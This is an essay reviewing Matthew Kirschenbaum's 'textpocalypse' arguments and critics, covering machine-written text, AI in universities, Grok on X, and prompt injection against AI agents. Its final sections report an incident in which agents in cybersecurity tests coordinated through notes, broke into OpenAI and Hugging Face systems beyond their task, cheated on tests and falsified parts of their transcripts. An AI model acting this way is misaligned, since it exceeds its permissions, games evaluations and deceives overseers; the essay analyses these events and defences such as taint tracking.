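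Bajohr's argument is weakest where it moves from unbearable doubt to indifference. Readers could instead rely on writers and publishers they already know and ignore the rest. Detectors have also become much better than Bajohr assumed when he wrote that no surefire method existed, though they don't help someone reading a short message. And people have so far cared a good deal about whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Around 2011 the Twitter account @horse_ebooks won a following for what looked like the accidental poetry of a broken spam bot. Bajohr recalls that many followers were disappointed to learn that artists had been writing the posts by hand. The dispute over the Caine Prize fits his exception for literature, but the anger over Vanderbilt's email concerned administrative prose, where he would expect readers to stop caring about authorship early.

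Bajohr extends the problem of models training on machine text to human writers. Since models favour what is probable, a new word or unusual grammar would hardly register in their training data. Their average style would then reach people through every writing tool built on them and become a norm that is hard to escape. In the extreme case, language would stop changing. Bajohr calls this scenario deliberately exaggerated. The experiments in which old data keeps models from collapsing don't address it, because a model could perform well and still make its users write alike.

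### Cheap words

Davin Heckman's May 2023 response in Electronic Book Review is friendlier to Kirschenbaum than most, and much gloomier. Heckman compares language to money, which lets strangers exchange goods and labour only while they trust it. Exploitation can destroy that trust. He thinks online platforms have already turned conversation into something to measure and sell. He expected a boom and then a bust, as a flood of convincing but hollow text devalued language further, until people left libraries with "wheelbarrows full of words" worth less than the paper.

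Heckman's deeper worry is about how people become who they are. He borrows the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea that individuals form themselves by taking part in a culture and drawing on what earlier people recorded. A machine that instantly supplies whatever someone wants to read or know cuts that process short. Heckman thinks a wise person knows how small their own mental library is and is curious about other people's. Communities would also gradually lose that curiosity if nobody needed to ask anyone anything.

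The comparison with money has limits. Banknotes are interchangeable, so forgeries reduce trust in all of them. But most texts come with a name or a source, so a reader can distrust anonymous product reviews and still believe a friend's letter. The inflation Heckman describes is most plausible where readers can't check the source, as with the unsolicited stories sent to Clarkesworld. The "great semiotic crash of 2024" that he jokingly predicted did not happen.

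Heckman is more persuasive about his own field. He says American scholars of digital media like to compare each new technology with older ones that also once seemed alarming. But they already know which of the older media became part of ordinary life and which stopped mattering, so the past looks inevitable to them. This encourages technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own course and society has to adapt. Heckman also blames a long history of industry and military money in media research. His own account of boom and bust sounds rather deterministic, though. He wants critics to be free to consider what might go wrong without first proving that it already has. That is a fair defence of an essay like Kirschenbaum's as a warning, but it doesn't support any particular prediction.

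Two months later Søren Bro Pold answered him in the same journal with *Textpocalypse Now?* (2023). Pold shares much of the worry but objects that a good part of the disaster has already happened. Academics under pressure to publish have for decades written far more than anyone can read. They use standard formats that make papers easy to skim, and institutions judge them by citation scores, which can be calculated without reading the papers. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer and science administrator, was already complaining about the excess of publications in 1945. Heckman had described language as a comfortable home that machines threaten to invade. Pold calls this a paradise myth, because technology has shaped writing at least since print.

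Pold's objection refutes the idea that human writing was in good condition before ChatGPT, but it is weaker against Kirschenbaum, who had said himself that people have automated text since the 1950s and that content farms came before language models. Pold also concedes that models can now imitate, almost perfectly, what readers use to decide whether to trust a text: its references, its tone of voice and the sense that somebody meant it. Even an unread academic paper had an author who could answer for it. Pold hopes that electronic literature, writing that experiments openly with computers, can teach people to read under these conditions, though it might help only the few people who read it.

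Heckman (2026) returned to the subject more calmly in *AI* on 1 October, connecting the anxiety about AI with two kinds of significance: the worth of signs and how a person comes to matter. Even where language serves mainly as a tool, he writes, people use ambiguity, omissions, lies and fiction to keep a part of themselves out of its reach. He draws encouragement from Michel de Certeau, a French historian who studied how ordinary people make do within systems that others control. Heckman's account implies that a flood of machine text would not end human expression, but it gives no reason to expect the flood to be small.

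### Whether it has all happened before

Pold's point about print is part of a broader objection that neither machine writing nor floods of rubbish are new. The historian Jill Lepore told the history of machine writing, which goes back more than 70 years, in The New Yorker in May 2026. She recalls, in a passage quoted by Longreads, a 1961 Life magazine headline warning that machines were taking over and might soon outthink people. In 1964 a Montreal publisher brought out a book of free verse credited to an LGP-30 computer. One line, in translation, reads "The apple shapes the world, but the rain enhances the grapes."

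This history shows that computers were writing, and people were panicking about it, before 2022. But computers now produce much more text. The LGP-30 filled a book, while one small group of linked websites in He and Govindan's study had published hundreds of thousands of posts. Kirschenbaum knows the earlier panics well, and has written about novelists in the 1980s who assured readers that a computer had not written their books. Those readers had no need to worry, because a word processor could not compose a novel. The same assurance would be informative now because a language model can compose one.

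Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, by the novelist and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard, makes the more hopeful version of the argument. "Slop" means low-quality AI output that people publish in bulk or push on others who did not ask for it. Béchard compares it with the cheap ballads and pamphlets that followed the printing press, and with Grub Street, the London district where poor writers in the early 1700s wrote whatever would sell. By 1908, some 8,000 nickelodeons, or five-cent cinemas, in the United States were showing mostly forgettable films all day. Each wave also produced something of value. Samuel Johnson and Daniel Defoe wrote for the Grub Street market, and the B-movie studios of the 1960s and 1970s trained Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese.

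These cases count strongly against the assumption that a mass of bad work must drive out the good. But the good work came from the people who did the hack work. Johnson earned a living and learned a trade in Grub Street, and nobody does either when a model writes the equivalent pamphlets. People who direct AI tools with care may learn something comparable, and Béchard points to AI works that museums have shown. Someone who lists ten unread e-books a week probably won't. The examples are also the successes that historians remember, which is the bias Heckman described. Béchard concedes that AI raises the stakes, since people can now make slop with almost no money or effort, and it takes up everyone else's attention and makes them doubt what they read.

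Kirschenbaum has answered the historical objection mainly by questioning its motive. He called this kind of historicism "a warm and anodyne blanket" (quoted in Bajohr's *Surface Reading LLMs*, 2025) because it reassures people that they will one day look back calmly on the present as well. Bajohr calls the remark polemical, and it doesn't refute the objection, since a comforting comparison can still be correct. Bajohr argues more convincingly that scholars who decide in advance that a new technology repeats an old one may miss what is new about it. In this case, the difference is that anyone can produce writing that readers can hardly tell from a person's.

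### Who profits from the writing

Kirschenbaum's recent lectures largely leave the question of quality behind. In *Textpocalypse Now*, a talk at the University of Pennsylvania on 17 April, Kirschenbaum (2026) proposed setting aside whether AI writes better than people and considering the political economy of writing: who produces text, for whom and for what profit. The talk draws on de Certeau too, but on his idea of a "scriptural economy," the modern order in which institutions use writing to organise knowledge and govern people, which gives power to those who control writing. Kirschenbaum also lectured at Oxford's Bodleian Library in October.

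The change of subject strengthens Kirschenbaum's argument, which no longer needs machine prose to be good, or to mean anything in Knapp and Michaels's sense, as long as somebody can make money from it. The evidence for that is solid and includes CNET's credit-card fees and the financial motives that He and Govindan found behind most machine-written sites. The Penn abstract goes further, describing a growing awareness that more and more online reading amounts to "eavesdropping on conversations amongst machines." But a machine-written article is not a conversation between machines, and the estimates of how much text AI writes don't measure how much of it answers other programs.

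Kirschenbaum, who is at the University of Virginia, is completing a book called *Textpocalypse: An Endgame for the Internet*, which Bloomsbury Academic plans to publish in 2027. Anyone describing such an endgame in economic terms will have to explain who pays for it. Advertisers want human customers, so a web on which machines mostly wrote for other machines would lose much of the income that now makes it worthwhile to generate so much text. Propagandists might still pay, but they also need human readers.

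## Later case studies: universities, government, Grok and AI agents

### Universities that rent their technology

Universities pay for AI, and Kirschenbaum has studied them more closely than he has any other institution. In May 2024 he and Rita Raley, a professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara, published *AI and the University as a Service* in PMLA, the journal of the Modern Language Association. The title adapts "software as a service," a business model in which customers keep paying to use software instead of owning it. A university run on this model provides lecturers, course content and degrees, at least "for now," while outside companies provide the technology, the delivery of teaching and the support services.

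The process began well before ChatGPT. Universities with tight budgets subscribed to Google's office software, the course system Canvas and the video service Zoom, and IT departments often made the decisions. When those companies added AI to their products, it reached campuses that had never separately chosen it. Kirschenbaum and Raley repeated the argument for a wider audience that October in *AI May Ruin the University as We Know It* (2024), published in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Earlier novelties such as classroom clickers and online courses ran on separate platforms. According to a passage in apicciano's blog post *The Chronicle of Higher Education has two articles on AI*, the new features are always on inside the systems everyone uses, and turning them off may require an administrator's permission. In the University of Maryland interview, Kirschenbaum extended the idea to contract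 teachers and bought-in courses. He also mentioned the university's contract with OpenAI and said nobody on campus knew who decides how the company trains its models.

Some of the evidence is solid. The University of Michigan launched its own AI services, based on GPT and other models, in August 2023, and Arizona State University announced a partnership with OpenAI five months later. An administrator at West Virginia University had raised the idea of replacing language teachers with an app. Other examples show only what companies would like to sell. Kirschenbaum and Raley describe a promotional video, posted by an account with about 6,000 followers, in which a professor is sad because students no longer need her classes. They also imagine a company that films lectures to help a university comply with disability law, trains its models on the recordings and licenses the models back to the university.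 None of these examples shows that students learn less or that a department has lost control of a course.

Better evidence on who makes the decisions comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), a report Kirschenbaum wrote with other members of an American Association of University Professors (AAUP) committee. In December 2024 the committee sent a survey to 5,000 randomly chosen AAUP members, and about 500 answered. Of those, 71% said that administrators overwhelmingly lead decisions about AI. Only 15% said they had to use AI, but nearly 81% said they had to use systems such as Canvas or Google's, which include predictive software. The committee concludes that many academics may be using AI without realising it. This fits the argument about outsourcing, though predictive software is not the same as a program that writes.

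Only one in ten of the invited members replied, and those with strong feelings about technology were probably more likely to do so. The committee warns that the results may not represent the AAUP's membership, let alone all academics. Some figures are also hard to interpret. The share who thought AI had made them or their colleagues less enthusiastic about the job is 76% in one passage and 38% in another, perhaps because only the first includes "somewhat worse." The committee wants faculty, staff and students to elect a body that would review technology contracts and could have harmful ones cancelled.

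Aarthi Vadde, a professor of English at Duke University, replied to the PMLA essay in the same journal. In *Inside and outside the Language Machines*, Vadde calls the diagnosis seemingly "airtight" but argues that teachers of writing, literature and languages can still shape whether and how students use AI in class. When colleagues asked whether Duke's English department should have an AI policy, Vadde said no and left the decision to each instructor. This is a good objection to the essay's pessimism, because a university's subscription to Canvas doesn't determine what its lecturers assign. It applies less to the teachers Kirschenbaum and Raley worry about most, who have heavy course loads or don't write their own syllabuses.

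Others want universities to build their own AI. In the Chronicle forum *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (Mounk, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), Hollis Robbins proposes private systems that draw on university libraries and scholarly databases. Ted Underwood has also argued in the Chronicle that higher education must lead the development of such tools, according to *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue*. Kirschenbaum and Raley are close to this position, as they call for public collections of training data modelled on HathiTrust, a shared digital library. But Michigan's services show that a university can put its own name on AI that still depends on a company's model.

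### The language commons

The call for public training data comes from a second argument in the PMLA essay. In September 2023 The Atlantic published a searchable index of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that developers had probably used to train several models. Many authors were furious to find their work in it. Kirschenbaum and Raley think the anger may be justified, but they find "property theft" too narrow a description of training on the books. They call it "an enclosure of the language commons," after the landowners who fenced off fields that villagers had shared. On this view, AI companies turn a common inheritance into a private product, and authors who respond only with copyright claims accept that culture is a market.

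The comparison to enclosure is imperfect because anyone can still read a book that a company has copied, whereas villagers could no longer use a fenced field. Authors were also selling many of these books, so the texts were not common property, even if the language in them was. Enclosure describes some side effects of AI better than the training. Robyn Speer, for example, lost free access to data from Twitter and Reddit.

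"We Haven't Been Here Before," Kirschenbaum's contribution to the 2025 Chronicle forum, is less hostile to the technology. He writes that language models can now provide "good-enough surrogates" for much of the writing that people do only for a salary or a grade, and insists that acknowledging this is not falling for industry hype. This raises the question of which writing students should still do themselves. In the same forum, Arvind Narayanan compares AI to calculators. Schools still teach arithmetic, but calculus students don't have to do tedious sums by hand, so universities could separate essential writing skills from incidental ones. Zeynep Tufekci replies in effect that writing is rarely incidental, because people use it to examine and develop their thoughts. One respondent to the AAUP survey had the same worry, and cared less about students' honesty than about their failure to learn.

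Kirschenbaum and Raley say explicitly that their argument about universities is not about what the technology can do, so it does not depend on AI performing badly. *AI University in Ruins* (2024), another essay in the same issue, points out that critiques of AI often rely on outdated models, a fault their argument avoids. A better model could even strengthen their argument, since universities would have more reason to subscribe to it.

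### AI as a reason for cutting public services

Kirschenbaum made a related argument about the US government in the May 2025 University of Maryland interview. That February, Rich McCormick, a Republican congressman from Georgia, had faced angry constituents at a town hall over job cuts at federal agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). When someone asked how the CDC would maintain its essential services, McCormick answered that AI could now do the work. Kirschenbaum pointed out that McCormick was not thinking of any existing system, or of how one compared with the agency's scientists. In Kirschenbaum's view, "AI" served as a "magic passphrase" that let a politician avoid the question.

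He infers from this and from the work of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that officials use AI as "cover for an extreme agenda," gaining control of sensitive data for a few people while everyone else loses services. He was developing the argument into a short book called *US of AI*.

The town hall is good evidence that a politician can use AI to dismiss a hard question, but one answer can't show why officials made the cuts. McCormick may have believed his answer. The word "cover" implies that the government would have made the same cuts without AI and wanted to hide its reasons. To support that, one would need to know whether agencies named a particular system before dismissing people, whether they had tested it on the work, and what happened to the service afterwards. Kirschenbaum's own view of routine writing also complicates the charge. If language models can produce much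 of the paperwork that people write for a salary, some official claims about automation will be true, though this reasoning doesn't extend to work like investigating a disease outbreak.

### Grok and what people on X believe

Elon Musk's company xAI offers Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on Musk's social network X. The legal scholar Patricia Williams wrote with alarm in the Chronicle forum that the federal government was adopting Grok. In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Tech Policy Press, 13 January 2026), Kirschenbaum argues that the chatbot is "uniquely dangerous" because of its place on X. Other chatbots have more users, but most of them answer one person in private, while Grok often answers in public.

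The danger, as he describes it, comes from three functions that reinforce one another:

- **Replies.** Anyone on X can mention Grok under a post, and its answer appears as a public reply that others can like, repost or dispute. During breaking news, users ask it again and again whether something is true.
- **Ranking.** In October 2025 Musk wrote that Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to choose what each user sees.
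- **Training.** Posts from X, including Grok's answers and the reactions to them, can become training data for later versions. So can Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia associated with Grok.

If Grok gives a false answer about a shooting, some people may repost it because they believe it and others because it is ridiculous. A system that ranks interesting posts higher may then show it to more people, and the next version of Grok may be trained on more posts that repeat the mistake. This could happen even if most users knew the answer was false.

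Kirschenbaum provides better evidence for the first function than for the other two, ranking and training. After the attack at Bondi Beach, in which a Muslim man, Ahmed al-Ahmed, took a rifle from one of the gunmen, Grok told users for several hours that the man was an IT professional named Edward Crabtree. The evidence for ranking is mostly Musk's announcement of a plan. Training could reinforce a mistake or correct it, because the data includes posts that correct the mistake as well as posts that repeat it.

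The examples include no measure of what users believed before or after reading Grok's answers. In the essay's opening case, from November 2025, Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus and picked him to beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Users shared the screenshots as a joke, which suggests they did not believe the answers. Kirschenbaum anticipates this objection and argues that an answer people reject still takes up space and attention. That is plausible but weaker than his main claim, that Grok maintains and manipulates a "consensus reality," which surely requires persuading some people. Researchers could test the main claim by showing Grok's replies to some users, hiding them from others and comparing the two groups' beliefs some weeks later.

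His claim that Grok is an "intentional instrument" also goes further than the evidence. Musk said that users had tricked the chatbot into the extravagant praise. Kirschenbaum rightly answers that Grok is open to manipulation either way, but if ordinary users can manipulate it, it is not simply its owner's instrument. He distinguishes Grok's errors from the random mistakes of other chatbots because Grok's repeatedly favour one side on race, gender and progressive politicians. That pattern would support his claim if it held up in a systematic comparison with other models, but a handful of striking cases isn't enough to establish it.

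Near the end he concedes that Grok may be one of the blunter weapons of its kind. He worries more that an insurer might quietly adjust the AI in a doctor's diagnostic system to serve its own interests. In this hypothetical example, as in his account of universities, people rely on rented software without knowing who shaped it.

### Agents that write to one another

In November 2026 Kirschenbaum declared that "the textpocalypse is here." Machine-written text is not yet the norm on the web as a whole, so the textpocalypse he originally defined has not arrived there. But *In the AI Era, Language is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) gives the word a second meaning. He is now less concerned with how much text machines write than with what a text can make a machine do. This concern develops the idea of the "write-write web" from his first essay.

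Kirschenbaum draws an analogy with the telephone network. Around 1970 John Draper, a hobbyist known as "Cap'n Crunch," made free calls by blowing a toy whistle from a cereal box into a payphone. The whistle's 2,600-hertz tone matched one that the network used as a command. This worked because the phone company sent voices and commands over the same lines. Kirschenbaum asks readers to imagine a network in which any spoken sentence might act as a command. He thinks the internet is moving that way because of AI agents, which are language models that can browse, run code and take other actions by themselves. An agent receives both its instructions and everything else as text, so an attacker can write text that the agent wrongly processes as an instruction.

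The analogy explains the weakness well, and Kirschenbaum admits that attacks of this kind are old. The warning is not entirely new either. A year earlier, *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) had described language as the most extensive attack surface in language modeling. But more models can now act on what they read.

But language and code differ more than Kirschenbaum suggests when he calls them "all but interchangeable." A computer runs a valid program as written, while a model may ignore a sentence, misread it or refuse to act on it. A sentence on a web page does nothing until an agent reads it and has permission to act in response, and people decide which permissions to give. The computer scientist James Mickens builds on this in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), which recommends taint tracking among other protections. In taint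 tracking, a system labels any data that a model produced, follows the label wherever the data goes and keeps the data away from protected parts of the system. Engineers can therefore restrict what a model's output affects without software that works out which sentences are dangerous, even if the boundary between language and commands disappears inside the model.

Kirschenbaum's main example is an incident from July 2026. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through written notes and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt investigated part of the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives a count of about 1,200 agents and more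 than 70,000 messages and files.

Kirschenbaum thinks commentators argued too much about whether the agents were conscious and overlooked the most obvious fact, that they communicated in writing. Other agents read each note, so it worked as a prompt. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports him on this. It lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident.

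Kirschenbaum's complaint applies more to the public debate than to the specialists who investigated the incident, who had not overlooked the writing. OpenAI wrote in August that the message boards were "at the heart of this incident." In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators lists the messaging among the main surprises.

The notes also don't explain why the agents wanted to cheat. Writing let them combine their efforts, but their reasons for cheating came from the tests and the training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that some of the test problems may have been impossible, and that OpenAI found the models had reached that conclusion themselves. According to OpenAI, 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Training had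 also rewarded some earlier cheating.

### Whether agents reason in text

Kirschenbaum then describes agents as entities that "reason" (the quotation marks are his) through explicit textual statements, and adds that they can only ever predict the next piece of text. Many current models do write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one, so the writing can affect what the model does.

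A model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through many layers of calculation and turns the result back into text. Mickens argues that because the calculation itself is not in language, a model's written account can always fail to represent it, a problem called "linguistic illegibility." Wijk and colleagues still learned a good deal from the agents' chains of thought, including that some had recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. But the written record was not completely trustworthy, because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated.

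Kirschenbaum's description fits what happened between agents much better than what happened inside each one. The agents ran separately and shared no memory, so they influenced one another through text. Inside each agent, the text was one part of a larger calculation that nobody could simply read.

The incident is also the closest thing yet to the endless loop in Kirschenbaum's 2023 essay. There was too much text for people to read, so the investigators had to give much of it to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable." But the agents they were investigating wrote on private systems during a test, so their messages can't be used to estimate how much of the public web consists of machines answering one another.

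### Extinction risk

Kirschenbaum doesn't seem to expect AI to destroy humanity, despite his apocalyptic vocabulary. The "existential threat" in the subtitle of his 2024 Chronicle article is to universities, and the textpocalypse is a disaster for writing. In mid-2026 he wrote on Bluesky, "My p-doom is low." P-doom is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often human extinction. One person might call 1% low, and another might call 10% low.

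He also questioned people who dismiss dangerous agents as mere autocomplete, although he himself said that agents can only predict the next piece of text. These positions are consistent because a system that only predicts text can still do harm. In the July incident, other software turned some of the agents' text into actions against real computers. Kirschenbaum's account doesn't depend on the agents being conscious or wanting anything in the human sense, so he can reject both the idea that they are awakened minds and the comfort that some critics take in calling them parrots.

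In the 2025 University of Maryland interview, he said, "I am not an AI-naysayer," and predicted "no Great Unplugging." He admitted to moments of wonder at the technology. He also listed social and environmental harms and accused people in industry and government of using AI opportunistically.

His case studies provide little basis for either a high or a low estimate of the risk of catastrophe. They explain who controls AI and how text can lead a machine to act, both of which matter to anyone worried about that risk. A low estimate also depends on how capable later agents become and whether their developers can contain them. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon.
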